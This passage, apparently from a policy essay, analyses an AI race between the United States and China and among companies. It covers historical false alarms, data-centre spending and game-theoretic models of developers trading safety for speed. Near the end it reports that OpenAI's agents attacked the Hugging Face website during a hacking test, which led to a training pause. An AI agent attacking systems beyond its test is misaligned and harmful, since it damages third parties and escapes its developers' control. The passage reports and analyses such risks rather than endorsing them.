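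Belfield also warns that secrecy helps false alarms persist. Officials sidelined Army and Navy analysts who doubted the missile gap, and classified the 1961 correction so highly that few people could learn of it. This is a problem for plans like Aschenbrenner's, which would lock down American laboratories to keep their discoveries from China. Better security might well preserve an American lead, but Chinese analysts would see American researchers stop publishing and could reasonably draw Flyorov's conclusion.

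Finally, Belfield urges scientists not to give up their power too easily, because neither the bomb nor the missile programme could have gone ahead without them. A reader objected that Szilárd had used his power very effectively and had only been mistaken about Germany. Belfield replied that he was thinking partly of what happened later. Once the facts changed, scientists could have threatened to leave, but only Rotblat did. In 1949 Oppenheimer and other leading physicists opposed building the hydrogen bomb, but after the government overruled them, work went ahead with their help.

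### Famous mistakes and reasonable bets

Famous cases are a biased sample. Another reader pointed out that Belfield based his essay on two false alarms and mentioned only in passing the cases where governments underestimated a rival. The Americans expected the Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, and they missed most of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Governments have also judged some rivals correctly, and Belfield suggests the naval race before the First World War as a possible example.

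Belfield accepted the criticism. He said he had never tried to find out whether mistaken races are more common than missed ones, and only wanted people to ask whether they might be in Ellsberg's position. He thought overestimates might be more likely, because military organisations and their suppliers can raise more money by exaggerating a threat. That seems plausible, but nobody in the discussion had counted the cases. A proper count would need to include every rivalry in which one government suspected another of racing, even those in which little happened. The six cases here can't show which mistake is more common either, but they do show that governments with large intelligence services have made serious mistakes in both directions.

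It can also be reasonable to act on an alarm that turns out to be false. A third reader accused Belfield of hindsight, arguing that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that the Americans were right to build one on the evidence they had. Belfield largely agrees, and calls the scientists "arguably right, ex ante", meaning before they could know how things would turn out. Popp and colleagues give this defence some support. They think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had started an aggressive project by about mid-1940, though its chances would have been poor.

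Such a bet can be right at one time and wrong later. Suppose that facing a German bomb without one of their own would have been ten times as bad for the Allies as the full cost of the Manhattan Project, and that having one would have removed the danger. Building it was then worthwhile if the chance of a German bomb was above 10%. Someone could reasonably have put the chance at 30% in early 1942. After the British reports of 1943 it was surely lower, and by the end of 1944 it was close to zero. By then, the same rule would have justified stopping the project, unless there was another reason to continue, such as the war with Japan.

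The rule stops working if the possible loss is treated as unlimited, because even a tiny chance of it then justifies carrying on. Groves came close to this reasoning in January 1944, when he thought a German bomb unlikely but still wanted every doubt removed. Some arguments for racing to AGI have the same form. If permanent subordination to China is so bad that any chance of it justifies a race, no evidence about what China is doing could justify slowing down. A more careful defender would say in advance what evidence would change the conclusion. For example, Beijing's decision to limit imports of advanced Nvidia chips should count as some evidence for slowing down.

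The harms of racing are easy to underestimate because they include what racing leads other countries to do. The Soviet Union got its bomb sooner because its spies had an American project to steal from. Belfield thinks the wartime rush to build a bomb may have brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade, and that a later bomb might have come after Stalin's death in 1953, when international control would have been more likely. This is much more speculative than his account of the German programme, because British scientists had already worked out that a bomb was feasible and the Cold War would have given both superpowers a strong reason to build one.

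### How AI differs

Ord regards the atomic bomb as a useful case study, but he lists several ways a technology like AI differs from it. The great powers are not fighting a total war, AI is not in itself a weapon, and companies and universities are developing it alongside governments. He also warns that even a very similar project might turn out differently a second time, because so much depends on chance and on individuals. For example, the American bomb might have come earlier if Briggs, the official who filed away the British report, had read it out to his committee.

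Some of the differences make a false alarm less likely. In 1958 hardly anyone outside the Soviet government could inspect a Soviet missile, but anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese models. Washington therefore has a much better idea of what Chinese AI can do than it had of Soviet missiles, except for models that companies have not released. Beijing's intentions are harder to find out. An aerial photograph could prove that a launch pad did not exist, but it cannot show whether a data centre is training an AGI or recommending videos.

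Other differences make an AI race harder to stop. ICBMs had no consumer market, and a government that lost interest could cancel its order. AI companies have customers and investors to satisfy whether or not China is a threat. Rotblat's colleagues had several reasons to stay at Los Alamos after the German threat had gone, and AI researchers in San Francisco have the added financial incentive of stock options.

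For defenders of racing, the most important difference is that none of these earlier technologies could design its own successor. An atomic bomb did not help physicists build a better one, except by showing them that it worked. If AI does begin to improve itself at an accelerating rate, the short American nuclear monopoly will be a poor guide to how long an AI lead would last. But the argument for a lasting lead would then need evidence about AI itself, which the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the two precedents its supporters cite most often, can't provide.

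## How much of the spending on AI does the race explain?

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the four American companies that build the most data centres, plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Capital spending pays for things that last, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. In January the total was about $640 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table also shows each company's free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and capital spending. The cash flow figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

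| Company | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Not all of this spending is for AI. About a third of Amazon's third-quarter spending went outside its cloud division. But AI accounts for most of the growth, and it is using up the companies' cash. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies spent $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish market report. A year earlier, their cash from operations exceeded their spending by $144 billion.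 Bank of America thinks the largest data-centre builders could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

OpenAI rents most of its computing power, so its plans overlap with these figures and can't be added to them. It told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on compute, and a presentation in July raised this to $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Part of that is Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced at the White House in January 2025, with a target of $500 billion over four years. Oracle said in November 2026 that it had raised all the money it needed for the current stage of construction for OpenAI, according to *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (ServerNews,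 2026).

Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, over three years, and later said it would spend more. Amazon spent more than $53 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, including its IPO, when Transformer reported on it. An American company that only wanted to stay ahead of Alibaba or Zhipu could do it for a fraction of what it is spending.

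### Why a contest makes rivals spend

Economists often analyse contests with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Each of n equal rivals spends money to win a prize worth V, and its chance of winning is its share of total spending. Each rival keeps spending until another dollar would raise its expected winnings by less than a dollar. At that point each spends (n−1)V/n², and together they spend (n−1)V/n.

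If the prize is worth $1 trillion, two rivals would spend $250 billion each, or half the prize between them. Five rivals would spend $160 billion each, or $800 billion in total, four-fifths of the prize. Each of the five would have a one-in-five chance of winning, worth $200 billion on average, so its expected profit would be only $40 billion.

That leaves little room for error, because companies have to spend according to what they think the prize is worth. If the five believe in a $1 trillion prize and it turns out to be worth $600 billion, together they will have spent $800 billion. Two rivals who made the same mistake would have spent $500 billion together, so as a pair they would still come out ahead.

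Sharing the prize can lower spending a great deal, but only if a company's share doesn't depend on what it spends. If $600 billion of the trillion goes to the five companies in equal parts whatever happens, they compete only for the other $400 billion and spend $320 billion on it. If they instead divide the whole market in proportion to their spending, they spend $800 billion, the same as if the winner took everything. Competing in AI can therefore be ruinously expensive even if several companies survive. Belief in a single permanent winner adds to the spending mainly by making the prize look larger.

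In the model, adding a Chinese company as a sixth equal rival makes each of the other five spend less, about $139 billion instead of $160 billion, because each has a smaller chance of winning. Fear of China raises American spending in this model only if it makes the prize seem bigger or the spending cheaper.

The 2026 spending can be explained without an enormous prize. Four equal rivals together spend three-quarters of V, so spending of $730 billion implies a prize of about $970 billion. Investors recently valued Anthropic alone at about $1.5 trillion, according to cash.ch's *Presse* (2026). Several years of spending at this rate would need a prize several times as large, but a very successful company could still earn that much from sales. The calculation overstates the prize needed, because losers in the model get nothing for their money, while a company that loses the race for the best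 AI model can still rent out its data centres.

Executives have explained their spending in similar terms. Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said it would be "very unfortunate" if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but he saw a bigger risk in being too slow if superintelligence arrived early. Both were worried about their own company's position. Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, admitted in October 2026 that it might be "more convenient" to spread the spending over 25 years, but called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity.

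### Rivals, customers and hopes of AGI

Alphabet's rivals are mostly in California. *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Alphabet's search advertising grew at the slowest pace in five quarters, and that the company concedes it earns less from a search answered by AI than from an ordinary one. Alphabet is still adding AI to its search engine, because people who prefer chatbots can go to ChatGPT. It also wants an agent that can shop for people, now that Meta has succeeded with one called Muse.

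Customers can also switch quickly between AI companies. OpenAI's share of combined business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after the release of GPT-6 in September, then fell back to the mid-30s. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile account of OpenAI's finances, takes these figures from a Wall Street Journal chart. A company that can lose that much of its share in three months has an obvious reason to keep training new models, regardless of what China does.

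Much of the spending also meets demand that already exists. In the third quarter, sales at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% to $33.2 billion. Google's cloud sales more than doubled, and Amazon's grew 39%. This much business from paying customers is hard to reconcile with the argument in *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026), by the campaign group Food & Water Watch, that Americans "only" need giant data centres because the United States is racing toward AGI.

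Some of those customers, however, are paying with investors' money. OpenAI's revenue rose by about half in the third quarter, to $10 billion, but its operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned, and much of that went to companies that own data centres. If investors lost faith in OpenAI, some of the demand for cloud computing would disappear.

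Those investors are partly betting on AGI. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, when it expects revenue to triple to $105 billion. Investors could believe those forecasts without believing in AGI, but a valuation of $1.25 trillion is harder to justify without expecting AI to do a large share of the world's work. Established cloud companies talk about AGI less. Fitzgerald found no mentions of superintelligence when Amazon and Alphabet presented their October results.

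Alvin Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that belief in a decisive advantage over China "drives hundreds of billions in capex commitments", but he gives no evidence from the companies' own decisions. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) cites a CNBC report on what had been worrying investors when AI stocks fell sharply in October and November: Amodei and Altman's talk of a slowdown, too much debt, gains for Democrats in the midterm elections, and Nvidia's role in financing after Huang's departure. The article doesn't mention competition from China.

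Nobody has measured what the companies would have spent if American politicians had never talked about China. The companies would probably still have planned most of the $720–740 billion, because they would have had the same customers and the same rivals in California. The China argument affects the total mainly by making data centres easier to build.

### What the China argument can buy

Besides money, building a data centre requires a permit, a grid connection and land, and governments have a say in all three. Investors worried about the midterms because they thought Democratic victories could delay construction.

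The federal government has helped companies build and power data centres. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews of large data centres and make federal land available for them. That month the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centres, including Oak Ridge. In November 2025 it lent $1 billion to the energy company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's power for 20 years. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the restart would help America win the AI race.

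A billion dollars is very little compared with what the companies spend themselves. Public contracts are small too. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth up to $200 million each. Their combined maximum of $800 million is about 0.1% of the four big companies' spending plans for 2026. These contracts can bring prestige and further government work, but they don't pay for the data centres.

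Tax relief could matter much more. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and warned of an "electron gap" with China, which was adding far more generating capacity than the United States. In the contest model, a credit covering 35% of costs would let every rival buy about 54% more computing power for the same amount of its own money. The real effect would be smaller, since the credit wouldn't cover everything and suppliers can't produce chips and turbines fast enough to meet the extra demand. Even a smaller gain could give a company reason to ask for help in the name of beating China when it already has plenty of other reasons to spend.

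The argument has been less persuasive to people who live near the sites. Food & Water Watch says that opponents defeated more than $130 billion of proposed data centres in 2026, and New York has paused new ones for a year. Kevin O'Leary, the investor behind the Utah project, has claimed that China funds the opposition. Food & Water Watch says that he has no evidence and that Fox News had to retract its coverage of the claim. OpenAI has considered the gentler approach of calling data centres "compute campuses", as Hale (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*.

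### Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner has also tested his case for an AGI race by investing on it. His hedge fund, Situational Awareness, gained 439% in the first half of 2026, according to The Business Times' *Citadel buys most of hedge fund Situational Awareness’ stock holdings* (2026). The fund reportedly held $45 billion at its peak, thirty times the figure Transformer gave.

The fund had borrowed heavily. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold* explains that at the start of July, for every dollar of its own, the fund held $1.60 of shares it expected to rise and had bet another dollar against shares it expected to fall. A 40% drop in the first group would by itself wipe out 64% of the fund's own money. That month two of its main holdings, the memory makers SK Hynix and Kioxia, fell by 55% to 65%, while some of the software companies it had bet against rose by as much as 50%. The fund lost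 67% in July.

The fund had to sell most of its $16 billion in public shares to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, at a 10% discount. The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026) reports that many of the shares recovered almost at once. CoreWeave, a cloud company, rose 47% in five trading days. Even so, the fund was up 88.5% for the year at the end of September. It had also bought back into AI. Several of its new holdings crashed in October, but the public filing doesn't show whether it still owned them by then.

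Aschenbrenner has stopped borrowing for now but hasn't changed his mind about AI. In a letter to investors dated 24 November, he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to Dina's *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (2026). He also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take in more than $1 trillion between them in 2027. OpenAI's own forecast is $105 billion, and IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) gives analysts' average forecast for Anthropic as $130 billion. Together, those forecasts are less than a quarter of what he expects.

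His results so far are weak evidence about whether he is right about AGI. The fund multiplied its money more than fivefold and then lost two-thirds of it within seven months, and the outlook for AGI can't have changed that much in either direction. His investments don't depend on an American victory. SK Hynix is South Korean, Kioxia is Japanese, and SharonAI, one of the fund's largest holdings in September, is Australian. The fund does well when spending on AI rises, whether the aim is to beat China, beat Google or meet customer demand.

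### Will anyone use all this capacity?

Critics think the United States is spending on the wrong thing. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues, as Ding does, that adoption matters more than invention, and criticises Washington for neglecting both adoption and the workers AI may displace. Graylin gives a military example. American forces reportedly planned operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old, partly because certifying a model for secret work can take more than a year, a delay that building more data centres would not have shortened.

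Spreading AI requires data centres, since a hospital that adopts AI needs somebody's computers to run it on. Most of the money spent on data centres is private, so cancelling one wouldn't pay for retraining anyone. The criticism that building them comes at the expense of spreading AI is fairer when aimed at government, because officials who are busy speeding up construction have less time for certification and training.

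The burden on electricity supplies is more direct. Food & Water Watch cites proposals for data centres that would draw up to five gigawatts, as much as 3.75 million American households use. Residents may face higher bills if the grid has to expand, and if a developer pulls out, they could be left paying for power lines and plants that nobody needs.

A crash would spread the losses further. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Alphabet alone has promised $924 billion in future purchases. After the October results, the big technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value, more than half of it at Alphabet. OpenAI is the weak point because so many others are relying on its promises as they build. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly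 20% below its own target, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in Freedom Bunker. But it has more than $100 billion in cash and similar assets, enough to cover its expected losses through 2027.

Defenders reply that people will use the computing power whether or not anyone reaches AGI. Pichai made this point in 2024 when he said Alphabet could put the infrastructure to other uses. The optical fibre that telecoms companies laid in the 1990s is a good precedent. Many of those companies went bankrupt, but streaming services later used the fibre.

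Chips don't last as long as fibre. Alphabet says about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The other 35% went on data centres, whose parts last from seven to 40 years. If demand arrives four years late, the buildings will be nearly as useful as ever, but the servers will be past most of their working life. Efficiency gains make demand for computing power even harder to forecast. Meta expects Muse to become more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. If Muse needs only a tenth of the computing power for the same work, people will have to use it ten times as much to keep the same machines busy.

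Cloud sales were growing fast enough in late 2026 that idle machines were not yet a problem. The spending looks reasonable for Microsoft, which has cash to spare and many kinds of customers, and much riskier for Oracle, which is building so much for a single unprofitable customer. If the spending didn't pay off, shareholders and lenders would take most of the losses, unless the government rescued the companies to keep America ahead of China. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the possibility of a federal "backstop" for its financing in November 2025, then said the company wasn't seeking one. David Sacks ruled out a bailout the next day, saying that if one of America's leading AI developers failed, others would take its place.

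## Does racing make developers less careful?

Whether racing makes developers less careful depends on how much they gain by skipping precautions and on who suffers if something goes wrong. Testing a model and building safeguards takes staff, time and computing power that a developer could use to get ahead, so a race may encourage developers to cut back on safety. That would put everyone else at risk, whereas competing by spending mostly risks investors' money. Aircraft makers also compete hard, but they usually take great care because a crash can ruin the company responsible.

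### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of success. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.6 has a 60% chance of building a useful AI and a 40% chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

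Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.8, the follower can overtake it by choosing just under 0.5. The follower would then have about a 50% chance of success, for an expected value of about 0.5. If it let the leader win, it would have an 80% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, for an expected value of 0.4. The follower therefore overtakes unless the leader lowers its own safety first. If the leader lowers its safety to 0.6, the follower would have to drop to 0.3 to overtake, which is worth no more to it than letting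 the leader win (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), so the leader doesn't need to go any lower.

In general, the follower stops trying to overtake when the leader's safety is no higher than the gap divided by the enmity. The leader's safety is therefore the smaller of that number and 1. With a gap of 0.3:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | None |

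In this model, doubling the gap has the same effect on safety as halving the enmity. The model is consistent with both Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a large American lead would make AGI safer and the argument that Washington and Beijing should try to become less hostile. It also suggests how race talk could lead to the corner-cutting that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about. If race talk convinces developers that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe, it raises enmity, and safety falls even though nobody's capability has changed.

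Armstrong and colleagues also examine how the outcome depends on what teams know about each other. The next table gives the average risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when capability can vary twice as much as safety can.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
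| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

Knowing more about capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about its own or its rivals' capabilities can't tell whether cutting corners would make a difference. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, while one that knows everyone's does so when a rival is close. But when enmity is low and cutting corners brings a large advantage, publishing capabilities can be safer than keeping them private.

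Adding teams usually increases the risk too. The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capability and capability affects the outcome much more than cutting corners does. Only weak teams cut corners in such a race, and adding teams makes a weak one less likely to win.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that everyone knows exactly how much risk each level of safety carries, and that a team willing to accept the tradeoffs can make its AI completely safe. No developer can do that yet, and without complete safety even a team with no rivals runs some risk.

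### When luck matters

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, but research is rarely that predictable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states compete, and a number called "decisiveness" sets how much a small performance advantage improves a state's chance of winning. With an advantage of 0.1, a state wins 62% of the time if decisiveness is 5, and over 99% of the time if it is 50.

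More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more tempting when it is likely to work. Decisiveness also affects whether publishing capabilities makes a race safer. A state that learns it is far behind may stop cutting corners because it has little chance of winning, but rivals that learn they are close may cut more. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, publishing capabilities becomes the more dangerous option when decisiveness rises above about 6.

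It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is, meaning how strongly a small advantage determines who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. That describes most new AI models, which suggests a dangerous race. But the top-ranked company changes often, so a small advantage doesn't guarantee victory.

In one extension of the model, the loser also runs dangerous tests before the race ends. This raises overall risk, partly because the follower tends to be less careful than the leader. In a fully decisive race with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6 and the follower only 0.3. Each state also gets less benefit from its own caution, since the other can still cause a disaster. In another extension, autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, so a democracy is less careful when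 its rival is an autocracy than when its rival is another democracy.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their predictions with one historical example for each of four situations. This is thin evidence, and some of the examples fit loosely. For example, they say that in the missile race of the 1950s, a state that thought it was far behind took great risks. The United States did build many missiles, but building more weapons is different from skipping safety checks.

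A wider gap may not always be safer, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study from GovAI, models a state that can deploy a risky technology before learning to make it safe. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this kind of model, a larger gap increases the risk when hostility is high. A country that expects to lose everything has little reason to wait until the technology is safe. If American policy widened the gap and convinced China that defeat would be permanent, it could therefore make China less careful.

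Competition among companies raises similar problems. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. If the market is large enough, firms race even though they can expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, because a firm that stays out will get none of the profits and may still suffer if another firm's AGI causes a disaster.

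### Katja Grace's objection

All these models assume that going faster helps a team, at least when its rivals are racing. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, disputes this. If an AI nobody can control would harm its builder along with everyone else, building it sooner may not benefit the builder. In Time magazine in 2023, she compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but anyone who sprints may break the ice under everyone.

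Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that racing isn't necessarily good for the companies just because, as people often point out, they are obviously doing it. She imagines several cities, each dragging a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same, without knowing whether the horse holds treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities do it is a poor reason to join in. This matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss any attempt at coordination as hopeless, and both arguments require racing to be the best selfish choice.

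A simple example shows how much depends on the payoffs. Suppose each country that races has an independent 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, uses the same figure for the risk of racing. Suppose also that winning is worth 1, losing 0.5, and the present situation, with nobody racing, 0.9. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows one country's expected payoff.

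| Its choice | If the rival waits | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Race | 0.85 | 0.54 |

Neither country wants to start racing, but each would race if the other did. If the present situation is worth only 0.7, racing is better whatever the rival does, even though both would be better off waiting, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. If losing is worth 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the present is again worth 0.9, waiting is better whatever the rival does. The two countries could therefore be in any of three situations, and an observer who saw both racing couldn't tell which.

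Defenders of racing can object to the numbers. If losing to China means being "enslaved", as Vice President Vance put it, losing might be worth 0. Racing is then clearly better than waiting once China has started. But as long as the present is worth 0.9, waiting is still better if China is waiting too. The worse someone thinks a Chinese victory would be, the more their case for racing depends on whether China is really racing, and so far Beijing's handling of its chips suggests that it is not.

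Developers may also think the risk is much lower than 15%, and some of them may be right. But the developer that thinks the risk is lowest will be the last to slow down, even if it is wrong. Grace adds that researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune can gain from a race that is bad for society. For example, whether Meta beats Microsoft matters a great deal to people who work there, even if it may matter little to most others.

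Her objection is strongest against the claim that racing is always rational, and weaker against someone who would happily stop but sees a rival continuing. Two heads of AI companies described themselves this way at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

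Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and build a model around it. Two firms keep improving their technology until they decide to stop, and every advance by the leader carries some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Suppose another year of work would raise a firm's profits by 10% if its rival made no progress. The firm continues while the risk of disaster is below about 10% a year. Above that level, it would rather stop if the other firm stops too.

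If each firm can immediately see the other stop, the race ends by the time the risk reaches that level. If they find out too slowly, or have too little trust in each other's rationality, both may keep going until there is a disaster. Faster detection usually helps, but it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh's result is consistent with the finding that information can make a race more dangerous. Knowing how capable a rival is may lead a firm to speed up, but knowing that the rival has stopped makes it easier for the firm to stop too. Even in the model's good outcome, though, firms tolerate a far higher risk than the public probably would, because they count only their own future profits.

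### Do people behave this way?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas on people recruited online and analysed the choices of 338 participants in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company in a technology race against another. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and also paid more. Each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest by the end won 100 points, worth £2.

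Players who won or tied could have a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The more often they had chosen Unsafe, the more likely this was. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In the 90% version, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each after nine rounds, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 each. But a single Unsafe choice could win the race against someone who always chose Safe, with only a 10% risk of a setback.

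The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and neither came true. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions. They also expected people's general willingness to gamble, measured with a separate task, to predict their choices, but it didn't.

The researchers added the 10% version later, and participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in it. One caption in the paper gives the opposite result, but the paper's summary figures are clear. The difference is fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation. It is also unsurprising, because two players who always chose Unsafe in this version could expect about 61 points each, slightly more than two who always chose Safe.

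In analyses that the researchers planned after seeing the data, participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In a simple version, this raised the odds by a factor of about 2.4, enough to turn a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe into about 70%. But in the type of analysis registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, it raised the odds by only about a third, and the effect narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

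The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant if the analysis leaves out what people did in the first round (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is the opposite, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. So the experiment offers some evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness, but very little that falling behind makes them reckless in general.

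The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they would have needed a version in which people developed the technology alone. They also acknowledge an important difference from AI. A setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt people who had no part in the race.

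Experiments like this can test how people respond to incentives, since the researchers know exactly what each choice is worth. They can show whether people retaliate, whether early choices persist, and perhaps whether monitoring would help. But they can't measure how careful a real company will be, because someone playing online for a few pounds doesn't have to worry about engineers resigning, regulators asking questions or customers leaving.

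### What companies have promised

Changes in companies' safety policies are some of the best evidence that competition affects real developers. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version built around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

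Anthropic's revised policy closely resembles the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The change is striking because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over how to develop AI safely. If competition can change Anthropic's policy, it will probably also sway companies that care less about safety.

OpenAI had written a similar exception into the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, under which it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's earlier policy also allowed it to consider lowering its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

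A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead, the world may end up in more danger than before. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that insists on more safety than its lead allows loses to a less careful team. But every company can make this argument about the others, and each judges its own carefulness. One company's exception can also trigger another's. Armstrong and colleagues describe how each team lowers its safety slightly in response to the others, until all of them are taking risks that none would have chosen at the start.

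Governments can do the same thing with regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He concludes that giving up safety rules for such a brief advantage makes no sense. But the race models suggest that a shrinking gap may make governments and companies more willing to give up safety rules.

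### What companies did in the summer of 2026

Several companies soon had to decide whether to act on their policies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

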